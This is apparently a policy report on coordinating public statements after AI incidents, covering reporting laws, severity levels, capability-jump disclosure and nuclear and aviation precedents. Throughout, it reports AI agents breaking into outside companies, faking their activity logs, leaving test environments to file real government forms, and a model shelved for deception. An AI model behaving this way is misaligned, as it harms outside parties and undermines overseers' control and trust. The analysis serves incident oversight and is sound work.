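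Complex cases that involve third parties will generally go on the slow track. Hugging Face was such a case, and the wiki probably was too, so the two deadlines that made the news would not have applied to the incidents that led OpenAI to write the framework. It also matters when the count starts. OpenAI said it had observed the six behaviours it disclosed that day "in the last six months", but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, almost a year before. Both can be right if OpenAI didn't notice the October behaviour until spring. A report made within six business days could then be prompt under the framework but come many months after the behaviour occurred.

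Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* (2026) describes a closed White House meeting in November at which the Super Intelligence Force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. The details deserve little weight, because Emergent sells software, relies on an unnamed official, and places the meeting both on a Thursday and on 14 November, which was a Saturday. If the report is right, agencies may still ignore the advice, and it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. GovAI, a more respectable source, had recommended piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.

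On 3 December the Justice Department announced guidance to help prosecutors judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI, as EconoTimes reported in *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Officials stressed controls on agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing. A company deciding how much to write down has to consider both the agency that promises leniency and prosecutors, who have made no such promise.

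### One invented incident under all the rules

Suppose on 22 February 2027 a model under test at an American developer exploits an unknown flaw in a file-transfer program, breaks into a freight company and copies staff passwords. The freight company's European booking system fails for six hours. Nobody is hurt. The developer's staff work out what happened at 9 a.m. on Wednesday 3 March and warn the freight company at 3 p.m. The developer has signed the EU code and the White House accord, and has adopted a copy of OpenAI's framework. The freight company is listed on a US exchange, and on Monday 8 March it decides the incident is material.

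| Rule | Does the incident trigger it? | Who tells whom | Latest date | Public statement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, if it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach | Developer to the AI Office and national authorities | 8 March | No |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No, because the model was not part of a high-risk system | Seller of the system to a national authority | 18 March, had it applied | No |
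| California's SB 53 | Probably not, without injury or catastrophic risk | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 18 March, had it applied; 4 March if lives were at risk | No |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Probably not, for the same reason | Developer to New York and Illinois | 6 March, had they applied | No |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Yes, if the stolen passwords put staff at risk | Freight company to a data protection authority | 6 March, 3 p.m. | Usually not |
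| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Yes for the freight company, probably not for the developer | Freight company to investors, through the SEC | 12 March | Yes |
| White House accord | It contains no reporting trigger | Control teams and auditors to the directors | None | No |
| October guidance, practices 8 to 10 | Yes, as a control incident | Developer to the freight company, the government and the public | None binding | Recommended |
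| Developer's copy of OpenAI's framework | Yes | Developer to the public | 11 or 19 March on the faster tracks; no figure on the slow one | Yes |

The framework's dates assume that reviewers classify the case on the day the developer discovers it. In December 2026, the table would no longer include the row for New York and Illinois, and it would add the Super Intelligence Force's 9 October demand that developers disclose incidents immediately. Aydogan (2026) reported this demand, which named no penalties, in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

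Only the victim, the freight company, has a legal duty to tell the public. If the developer puts the case on the slow track, the company's filing of 12 March could be the first public statement about the incident, nine days after the developer knew. The company would have to describe an attack by a model about which it knows only what the developer has told it. By then, the AI Office would have held a confidential report on the same event for four days. The table doesn't cover what the press officer should say if a journalist calls Brussels on 10 March, or how the developer would learn what the press officer will say.

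The developer's warnings also start other parties' deadlines. Its warning at 3 p.m. on 3 March starts the freight company's 72-hour deadline under the GDPR. If the developer had waited a week to be sure of its facts, the freight company's deadline would have been a week later.

Nearly every deadline here runs from discovery, so the nine days before the break-in was discovered don't count. There was a similar gap with the false homicide tip of July. Anthropic noticed the tip only in late September, and the Philadelphia police heard in early October. Hoefer reports that the police complained about a delay of roughly two months. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew it had anything to report. Under rules like these, poor monitoring gives a company more time to report. A protocol can at least make the gap visible by requiring every public statement to give the dates of both the event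 and its discovery.

### What the rules leave unsettled

Five of the table's nine rows cover confidential reports to authorities, and one covers reports to a company's own directors. The other three (Item 1.05, the October guidance and the company framework) cover public statements. Of these, only Item 1.05 has the force of law.

None of the nine specifies how a developer and an overseer should coordinate their statements. Item 1.05 comes nearest. If the US attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, a company may delay its filing by 30 days, then by another 30, and in extraordinary circumstances by a final 60, for a total of up to 120 days. But the attorney general has no say over the wording, and the government makes no commitment about its own announcements during the delay.

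On 2 September 2026, CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Communicating Under Pressure* (described in SecureWorld's *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Crisis Comms*). The guide is for service providers in general, not for AI developers. According to a summary by Executive Gov, it advises companies to state what they know and don't know, keep updates in one place, avoid marketing language, and coordinate with government or law enforcement before saying who was responsible for an attack.

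That last piece of advice does coordinate public statements, but it is voluntary and covers only who was responsible for the attack. It has the company check with the government but does not require the reverse. It also assumes that the attacker is someone other than the company. After a breakout, the developer is the source of the attack as well as a witness to it, and the agency it consults about attribution may also be investigating it.

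Companies' internal rules are no more specific. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI sends reportable incidents to the authorities within the legal deadlines and considers whether any other outreach "is advisable". Leaving public disclosure to a company's judgment can delay it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and then did so because *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

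### What the parties may not publish

Secrecy rules restrict overseers more than developers. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, officials who receive an incident report must protect the trade secrets and confidential information in it, while the developer that filed the report can usually talk about it freely. If the developer then gives the public a flattering version, the overseer may know it is misleading but be unable to say so. The developer can partly fix this by agreeing in advance that the overseer may always confirm that a report exists, when it arrived and which category it fell under. That agreement would have let the overseer answer the question Alex Bores asked about OpenAI's wiki report.

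Trade secrets justify withholding less than companies tend to claim. A developer has good reason to withhold model weights, training methods and the exact design of its monitoring, but it rarely needs to withhold the date of an event, the number of organisations affected or the harm done to them. Under SB 53, a developer may black out trade secrets, or details that would endanger security, in the safety documents it must publish, but it must describe what sort of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The same rule would suit incident statements, whose readers currently can't tell whether missing information is a trade secret or was left out for some other reason.

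Criminal law creates a different problem when an AI agent acts uninstructed. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta argue that in such cases there is no clear responsible party. Investigators may still want details kept quiet while they work out who is responsible. Prosecutors who use a grand jury must keep its proceedings secret, but witnesses generally don't have to. A company therefore shouldn't say that it "cannot comment" because of an investigation when it means that its lawyers would prefer it not to.

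The lawyers' concern is reasonable, because a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer notes that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A plaintiff's lawyer would much prefer the "should have" in OpenAI's August summary to the "could have" in its technical report. If the parties to a protocol want early and frank statements, they need to agree in advance how overseers will treat an admission that later turns out to be wrong, since reassurance after the incident comes too late to affect the draft.

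National security restricts overseers most. Agencies that test models for hacking or weapons risks may classify the results, and an official who has seen them may be unable to confirm or deny a capability jump, or to explain why a developer's public description is incomplete. The agency can still say publicly that it has tested the model and cannot discuss the findings. It should use the same statement after every test, even when the findings are unremarkable, or people will take the statement as a warning.

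Rule 10b-5, the US securities anti-fraud rule, applies to private companies that sell shares as well as listed ones. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a half-truth can violate the part of the rule on misleading statements, but pure silence does not. To a cautious lawyer, silence is therefore safer than a holding statement, which is incomplete by design. The best protection is for the statement to list what the company does not yet know. A draft can also contain news that would move a share price, in which case everyone who sees it before publication becomes an insider and must not trade on it. A short clearance window with a fixed list of readers reduces that risk. During a share offering, regulators may also treat publicity about a company's models as an attempt to sell its shares, which is a further problem for Anthropic, which filed for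 a stock-market listing in October.

Unpatched flaws give companies the strongest reason to withhold information, but they justify withholding only limited details. Naming a vulnerable product, as happened with Artifactory in July, invites others to attack it, but a company can announce that a break-in happened and whom it affected without identifying the product or the flaw. Item 1.05 similarly allows companies to omit technical details that would impede their response. In the invented incident, the maker of the file-transfer program might face a separate deadline. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, from 11 September 2026, software makers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a flaw in their product. The Act defines exploitation as the work of a "malicious actor", and this definition does not seem to have been written with a program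 trying to pass a test in mind.

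## Which events start the protocol: severity levels and capability jumps

A joint communication protocol takes effect only when someone decides that an event falls under it. If the parties haven't agreed in advance which events qualify, whoever classifies an event also decides whether the public hears about it, already knowing how bad the news would look. OpenAI had no written standard that put the DseWiki posts in the same class as a break-in, so it could treat them as research without breaking its own rules.

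Defining severity levels in advance doesn't stop people from arguing over which level an incident belongs to. Software companies have long graded their outages by severity, and *What does the term severity mean*, from Adaptive Capacity Labs, describes how people inside those companies use the grades for their own ends. A manager who wants to hire more people benefits from a few severe incidents, while a supplier whose contract promises refunds after severe outages benefits from calling them moderate. AI developers would have a similar incentive if a grade decided whether they had to face the press.

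The parties can limit this by basing the trigger on facts that an engineer on duty could check, such as whether an agent reached a machine outside the company. They can also let someone other than the developer decide whether the trigger has been met. US federal agencies already accept this for hacks of their own systems. Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, they file a report and CISA sends back a risk rating within one hour.

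### Competing definitions

In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" using the word "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. If an agent obeys commands that an outsider hid in a web page, the agencies don't treat the result as primarily a control incident. They define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Neither definition requires harm.

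One of Anthropic's test models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer recounts that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. This still looks like a control incident, because the model left its exercise and entered a real government process.

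California, New York and Illinois use the much narrower term "critical safety incident". In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the Hugging Face break-in against the one part of the definition that doesn't require harm, which covers models that deceive their developers. They were unsure the agents had done this, since they might only have been using every available means to finish their task. The exception for tests built to provoke deception arguably didn't apply, because this test measured hacking skill and nobody had planned an attack on a real company. They found it hardest to argue that the break-in, which injured nobody, showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

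California officials told state legislators on 10 August that the law did not cover the break-in. METR's findings followed on 26 August and, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, included agents faking parts of their own activity logs. That is fairly good evidence of deception, but the state had already given its answer. Arnold and Llerena had predicted this problem in July. It arises because lawmakers made the duty to report depend on facts that usually emerge only from a report. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

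Researchers tend to define incidents by harm. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count any event that caused real-world harm or could have. They don't claim that this definition is ready to apply, and "could have" could cover a great many events when an agent has internet access. But the definition does include misuse, which the US agencies' term leaves out. When hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure, the model was following instructions, so there was no control incident.

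| Event | October guidance | State laws | Wei and Heim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Control incident | No, according to California | Incident with harm |
| Model files visa forms on the live site | Control incident | Almost certainly not | Near miss at most |
| Hackers use Claude Code for espionage | No, because the hackers instructed it | Probably not, without deaths or enormous damage | Incident with harm |
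| Agent tries to leave a test and a firewall stops it | Near-miss | No | Near miss, if harm could have followed |

A protocol for public statements needs to be as broad as the October guidance and also cover misuse. It also needs a trigger that works before anyone can prove harm, as some older industries already have. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives the example of a US nuclear plant that notified its regulator in 2024 because a secondary containment structure had been out of action for eight hours. Under US biosafety rules, a spill counts as an incident even if nobody came close to falling ill.

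Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built similar triggers for AI. Help with a weapon of mass destruction, the theft of model weights or a developer's loss of control over a model calls for international action, whatever the harm so far. They took the idea from the World Health Organization, to which countries must report even a single case of smallpox. They also group small incidents that share a cause and judge them together, as EU rules require banks to do with computer failures. This matters for cases like DseWiki, where each post was trivial on its own.

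Gomez and colleagues applied their framework to ten past or alleged incidents. Five called for international coordination, two for an alert, and three for no international response. This is a limited test, because they used their own rules on only ten cases and other assessors might have judged differently. One of the three cases needing no international response also shows why the framework would have to be changed before it could be used for public statements. OpenAI had allegedly flagged a user's violent conversations without telling the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. Gomez and colleagues ruled the case out because the AI had not caused the attack. Foreign governments may have had nothing to do, but people in the town would expect a public statement.

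### The nuclear scale and Fukushima

Nuclear regulators have had a public severity scale since 1990. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, countries described the same event differently, and some, including France and Japan, developed their own scales, according to training slides from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA then worked with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency to produce the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* describes INES as a tool for promptly communicating how much an event matters for safety.

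Level 0 is for deviations with no safety significance, levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each step roughly ten times worse than the one below. According to another set of IAEA slides, raters consider radiation that reached people or the environment, damage inside the site, and the failure of safety layers that should have prevented both. The worst of these determines the rating. Failed safety layers alone can raise an event as high as level 3, so the scale covers near misses as well as accidents.

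The authorities of the country where the event happens choose the rating. They may issue a provisional rating while the facts are unclear and revise it later, according to Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. *The International Nuclear Event Scale*, a page from Japan's atomic energy research agency (JAEA), says they then settle on a final rating and explain any difference from the provisional one. More than 60 countries have a national officer for the scale.

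On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, provisionally rated the accident at level 4 on 12 March, the day the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. By 15 March the French regulator was publicly calling it a level 6. On 18 March the Japanese regulator raised its rating to level 5 for each of three reactors. On 12 April it rated the plant as a whole at level 7, the top of the scale, which only Chernobyl had reached before.

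The last change followed new estimates of how much radioactivity had escaped. The two Japanese estimates were 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels, well above the several tens of thousands at which level 7 begins. Most of the release had happened in March, so people heard the worst rating when the danger from new releases had already fallen. Many headlines equated Fukushima with Chernobyl, which had released about ten times as much.

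Critics concluded that the early ratings had been too low and the final one too late. The regulator also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, which made low ratings look suspicious even where missing data explained them. The scale had no level above 7, so it could not show the difference between the two accidents. Denis Flory, the IAEA's head of nuclear safety, said in 2012 that the scale had not done its job as a communications tool (Dalton, 2012, *INES 'Did Not Play Its Part' In Fukushima-Daiichi Communications*). He added that the hardest part for the IAEA had been giving an independent view.

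After the Fukushima accident, Japan replaced the regulator in 2012 with one outside the ministry, and the IAEA began work on guidance for using the scale in severe accidents. In August 2013 the new regulator raised a leak of radioactive water at the plant from level 1 to level 3. Dalton (2013), in *IAEA Document Reveals Concerns Over Fukushima Communications*, reports that the IAEA then advised Japan to consider a communications plan, because a long run of low ratings during the clean-up could confuse people. In 2014 the IAEA published guidelines for national authorities, *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. No accident of Fukushima's size has tested these changes since.

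The Fukushima evacuation shows the main weakness of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale as a model for AI. Officials evacuated people on 12 March 2011 because of what the reactors might do next, but the level 4 rating covered only what officials thought had already happened. Residents therefore could not use the rating to decide whether to leave.

### A four-level scale for AI incidents

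Severity scales for AI incidents already exist. Chinese guidelines from September 2025 sort incidents involving generative AI into four levels (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Under MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model reads reports of an incident and grades 13 kinds of harm from negligible to catastrophic. This helps count harms across many cases, but an AI escape that hurt nobody would be graded negligible. Under the October guidance in the United States, each developer is to set up its own severity scoring, and incident severity scores remain an area for future work.

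The severity level for public statements should depend on what people outside the company need to know or do.

| Level | Test | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contained | An agent breaks a limit inside the developer's own systems, or there is a near miss | A monthly count, with a line on each event |
| 2. Outside contact | An agent acts on an outside person or system without permission, but reaches no private data and costs nobody money or service | A dated notice, once the affected party has had its warning |
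| 3. Break-in or damage | An agent, or someone misusing a model, reaches private systems or data, or costs somebody money or service | A holding statement with the time of the next update, and confirmation from the overseer that it has a report |
| 4. Public danger | People outside need to act now, because the activity is continuing, lives or essential services are at risk, or somebody has stolen model weights | An immediate warning with instructions, through channels that reach people who never visit the developer's website |

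The parties would also need rules for using the scale. The developer proposes a provisional level, the overseer or an affected party can raise it, and anyone who lowers it must publish a reason. Each rating should include the highest level that the parties can't yet rule out. Under this rule, Fukushima might have started as "level 4, possibly 7". Events with a common cause count as one event. Level 1 events are reported as a monthly count, which follows from the IAEA's advice to Japan, because a separate alert for every minor escape would teach people to ignore alerts.

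Three events from the summer of 2026 show where this works and where it strains.

On 4 July, agents that had gained administrator rights over some of OpenAI's internal systems made changes to one of them that knocked out a service. OpenAI withdrew the rights, patched the system and went on training, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Taken alone, this outage is level 1, and the public would have read one line about it in August, after the break-in at Hugging Face. The rule about common causes gives a better result. Staff had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, which might have been enough for a level 2 notice in June if any of the agents had touched an outside system without permission. The notice would probably not have prevented the break-in, but it would have given Hugging Face a good idea whom to contact when it found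 a swarm of unknown agents in its servers.

The DseWiki posts are level 2. Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, judged them "less severe" than the earlier incident but still worrying (Clark 2026, *Import AI 472*). Nobody lost money and the site was nearly dormant, though the moderator who had to delete the posts might have argued for level 3. If the visitors from OpenAI's network on 21 June understood what they saw, a notice was due around the end of that month, more than two months before Reuters reported the story.

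The Hugging Face break-in is level 3 because the agents took private data and credentials. On 16 July, when nobody knew whether the agents would return, a fair rating would have been "level 3, level 4 not ruled out". OpenAI could rule out level 4 only after accounting for every copy of the models involved, and it was still shutting down a related version on 29 July.

A severity scale for single events doesn't work for continuous harm. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. On any severity scale, a steady rate like this would trigger the protocol either every week or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest following banks, which track fraud losses and act when they rise above the normal level. Developers could publish such rates regularly and make a statement when one changes sharply, though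 they would first have to agree on what to count.

### Capability jumps

When a model suddenly becomes much better at hacking or biology, there may be no victim to complain, no outsider who has seen the test results and no law that requires a report. The developer may not be sure the result is real. What the public learns then depends almost entirely on what the developer chooses to announce, and on standards it wrote itself.

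OpenAI made such an announcement on 7 August 2026. It said that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be its first to reach "critical" hacking ability under its own safety framework, and it paused internal uses of Astra that fell short of new security rules. In September it shelved a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI both set the standard and judged that the model had missed it. Outsiders learned that the model was more capable and less reliable, but they had no common measure of either.

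In November, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold, which concerns weapons that already exist. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the conclusion but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden leap in advance. If a protocol's trigger is tied to a test result, it fails whenever the test does. Publishing negative results is still worthwhile, because if developers report only when a model crosses a threshold, outsiders can't tell whether silence means a low score or no test.

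The US government has thresholds or criteria but hasn't published them. In August 2026 the White House completed a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit advanced models for up to 30 days of government review of their hacking abilities before release. Officials briefed the companies privately on 4 August and didn't plan to release the details, the Center for AI Safety reports. Senate Democrats asked for a public framework, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the existing one. There is a reasonable case for keeping test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but a much weaker one for hiding which abilities the government worries about. If the thresholds are secret, a company can't promise the public a statement when a model crosses one.

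*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that government agencies and national laboratories publish common hazard levels for AI within six months, modelled on nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels. People could then compare OpenAI's "critical" threshold with Anthropic's "higher" one. Until such levels exist, a protocol has to use each company's own categories.

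The protocol can use two triggers. The first comes from a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025. Zhang and colleagues describe its "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and its "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk. Under a protocol, approaching a yellow line would lead to a confidential notification to the overseer. Crossing a red line, or being unable to show that the model has not crossed it, would lead to a public statement. The second trigger is a change in the company's conduct. If a test result makes a developer delay a release, restrict a model or tighten security around it, the result was important enough to report. OpenAI's pause in August would have qualified regardless of its framework. Employees can see such a decision, so it is harder to explain away than a score.

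### Checking a claim before people act on it

A capability claim also needs someone to check it. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-produced, computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The result settles half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, the best-known open questions in mathematics. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

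The criticism is the most useful feature for a protocol. The committee confirmed the main claim and, in the same document, included criticism that a company press release would probably have left out. Its members signed the document and could examine the whole proof. The evaluators who studied the Hugging Face break-in had less freedom. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research covered only 18 days of events and agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked.

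Unlike a proof, evidence that a model can design a pathogen could be dangerous to publish, because it might help someone make one. Examiners of a dangerous capability would therefore need access to the model and could publish only their conclusion, though that conclusion can still be specific. In April 2026 the UK's AISI said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take an expert 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. A security manager can use that information, but it doesn't explain how to carry out the attack.

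### Announcing early or waiting

The best argument for announcing early is that other models catch up quickly. The UK's AISI found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A hospital that hears about a new hacking skill only when the model goes on sale may have less than half a year before criminals can run something similar on their own machines, with no company monitoring them. If the developer tested the model three months before release, announcing the skill then would have extended a four-month warning to seven. Arnold and Llerena add that companies often use their strongest models internally first, so without early disclosure governments will keep being surprised by systems that already exist.

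However, announcing a capability jump can speed up AI development. The most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it worked, and the attack on Hiroshima revealed this to every government. A developer that reveals an unexpected ability shows its rivals which line of research works, even if it withholds the method. Rivals may then cut their testing short, and governments may decide that they must not fall behind. Thieves learn whose model weights are worth stealing. Investors may move money on a preliminary result, and the company gets free advertising.

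The risk of hype is the easiest to reduce. A claim is more believable when the company gives something up to make it, such as pausing its own use of the model, and when an outside examiner confirms it. Racing is harder to deal with because the harm is greatest in the cases that matter most. Developers who are a few months apart learn little from hearing that a competitor has improved as expected, but a lot from hearing about a jump they didn't expect.

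That suggests deciding the statement's content and timing separately. The statement can name the field (such as hacking or biology), the threshold the model crossed and the safeguards now in place, and leave out the training method. The developer should tell the overseer immediately. The public statement can wait, and a sensible maximum would be 30 days, the length of the White House review. It should come sooner if outside users get access to the model or the news leaks. In the meantime, overseers can warn the people who run hospitals, power grids and banks. An overseer that wants more than 30 days should have to announce that a review is under way and when it will end.

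## Who speaks first

When an event is serious enough for a public statement, the affected party, the developer or the overseer could speak first, or all three could publish together. None of these choices should delay a private warning to people who can still protect themselves.

### What each party can truthfully say in the first hours

| First speaker | What it can truthfully say | What it probably doesn't know yet |
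|---|---|---|
| Affected party | Somebody got into these systems, and users should take these steps | Who did it, why, and whether the intruder went elsewhere |
| Developer | Our model did this at these times, and we have stopped it | How much damage it did to others, and whether other copies behaved the same way |
| Overseer | We received a report at this time and are examining it | Whether the developer's account is complete |
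| All at once | Only what everyone has already agreed on | Everything above, until the parties have compared notes |

The affected party has the best claim to speak early, because its own users or residents may need to act. It usually hasn't signed the agreement between developers and governments, so the agreement can't stop it from speaking. It can also describe an intruder's behaviour without knowing the intruder's identity. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets and wasn't looking for anything a human attacker could sell. This behaviour was a good clue that the intruder wasn't an ordinary thief. But some affected parties never notice the incident, as with the false homicide tip in Philadelphia, and others are a single volunteer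 moderator with no press office.

The developer usually knows the most, but it also has the most to lose from a full account.

An overseer reaches more people than the developer and has less commercial interest, but in the first hours it mostly repeats what the developer has told it. A joint announcement avoids contradictions on the first day, but it has to wait for the slowest legal review, and readers can't tell which party vouches for which sentence.

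### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That morning the lieutenant governor, William Scranton, relied on information from the utility, Metropolitan Edison, and told reporters that everything was under control. By the afternoon he said the situation was more complex than the company had led the state to believe. On 30 March staff at the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) misunderstood a radiation reading and recommended an evacuation, which the state's radiation experts thought unnecessary. Governor Richard Thornburgh then advised pregnant women and young children near the plant to leave.

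The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that neither the utility, Metropolitan Edison, nor the NRC had a specific plan for informing the public. Metropolitan Edison lost credibility with officials and reporters within three days, partly because it was slow to confirm bad news. Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, deliberately said nothing, even when its executives believed others were giving out false information.

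On the third day of the Three Mile Island accident, Governor Thornburgh and the White House informally agreed to divide public statements by subject among three offices. Harold Denton, a senior NRC engineer who became famous as the single technical spokesman, would make all statements from the site about the plant's condition. The governor's office alone would comment on evacuation, and the White House would coordinate comment on federal relief.

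The commission concluded that the agreement had brought some order but left two gaps. Nobody had the job of collecting and publishing information on radiation outside the plant, and the utility had no public role. Even the NRC gave conflicting accounts. On the evening of 31 March the Associated Press, citing an unnamed NRC source, reported that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode within days, and Denton had to tell reporters that there was no near-term danger of an explosion.

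After an AI incident, the list of other places an agent has been is the equivalent of radiation readings outside a nuclear plant. Nobody was responsible for publishing that list in July 2026, and OpenAI did not mention four further services until a week after its first statement. Developers, affected parties and overseers can avoid this by agreeing on who covers each subject as well as the order in which they speak. The developer would cover what its system did and where it went, the affected party would cover the harm to its own systems, and the overseer would advise the public.

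### Air accidents and the party system

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, comes closest to having a rule that the overseer speaks first. It lets manufacturers and airlines join an investigation as "parties" because it needs their engineers. Under the regulation reproduced on FindLaw, parties must promptly give the NTSB what they learn and need approval to release it before the NTSB does. They may use the information internally to fix a safety problem. Each party's representative must also certify that they are taking part to help the safety investigation, not to prepare for litigation.

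The system depends on companies valuing their place in the investigation. On 23 March 2018 Walter Huang died when his Tesla Model X crashed in California. Four days later Tesla wrote that it planned to share no more details until the investigation ended. Three days after that, it announced that Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, had been on and that the car had not detected Huang's hands on the wheel for six seconds before the crash. Korosec (2018) reports in *Behind Tesla's War of Words With the Federal Agency* that Tesla then blamed Huang in a statement, after his family had hired a law firm.

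On 11 April the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, told Elon Musk by phone that the board was ending its agreement with Tesla. In the letter confirming this, the NTSB (2018) complained that Tesla's statement was incomplete and speculated about the cause. Tesla said that it had ended the agreement itself.

Tesla told Fortune (2018) that an agreement preventing public release of information for over a year was "unacceptable", and accused the NTSB of giving the media partial information while stopping Tesla from replying. A company under attack in the press does have a grievance if it must wait a year or two for the final report. But the NTSB published a preliminary report in June 2018, less than three months after the crash. It showed that the warnings to Huang that Tesla had publicised came more than 15 minutes before the impact, and that the car sped up in its last seconds. Tesla's facts were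 true, but its selection of them made the driver look worse. In 2020 the NTSB cited both Autopilot's steering and the driver's distraction as causes.

Boeing broke the same rule in 2024, during the NTSB's investigation of a door plug that blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. On 25 June a senior vice president, Elizabeth Lund, gave reporters unpublished information and suggested possible causes. The NTSB (2024) wrote to Boeing that some of her statements were inaccurate or contained information new to investigators. It kept Boeing as a party to the investigation but cut off its access to the information investigators were producing. According to the NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024), Boeing also lost the right to question other participants at the August hearing.

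Expulsion from the investigation would be a weaker penalty for an AI developer than for an aircraft manufacturer. After most air crashes the NTSB has the wreckage and the flight recorders, so a manufacturer that loses access loses a lot. After an AI incident the logs are on the developer's servers, so an overseer that expelled the developer might lose its own access to the evidence. No AI overseer has the NTSB's record of independent investigation. An overseer that learns of an incident through a notification also can't give the first account of it without delay.

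Two parts of the NTSB's practice do carry over to AI incidents. Early statements contain only verified facts and leave the cause for later. The duty to stay quiet also comes with a duty to share information, which suggests that a developer should tell the press nothing about an incident that it hasn't already told the overseer.

### Software flaws and fixed deadlines

Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software face a similar timing problem. If they publish at once, attackers can use the flaw before a fix exists. If they tell only the software's maker, it may do nothing. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately, and both sides keep it secret for an agreed period, called an embargo, before publishing.

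Researchers at Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software security flaws, spent more than a decade letting the software's maker choose when to disclose a flaw. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). The team now gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw, and publishes the details 30 days after any fix that meets the deadline. By July 2025, makers had met the deadline for 95.5% of 2,131 flaws, and Google had extended it in only 10 cases. These are Google's own figures, and the team acknowledges that some makers may prioritize its reports over other people's. Still, a deadline that is rarely extended seems to work better than letting the slower party choose the date.

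OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) takes the older approach to flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' software. It sets no strict timeline and usually requires the maker's consent before publication. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI explained that its models would find more bugs, and more complex ones, that might take longer to fix. That is a fair reason to be patient with a volunteer who maintains free software, but it would be a poor basis for incident statements, because the party asking for more time would often be the one whose model caused the incident.

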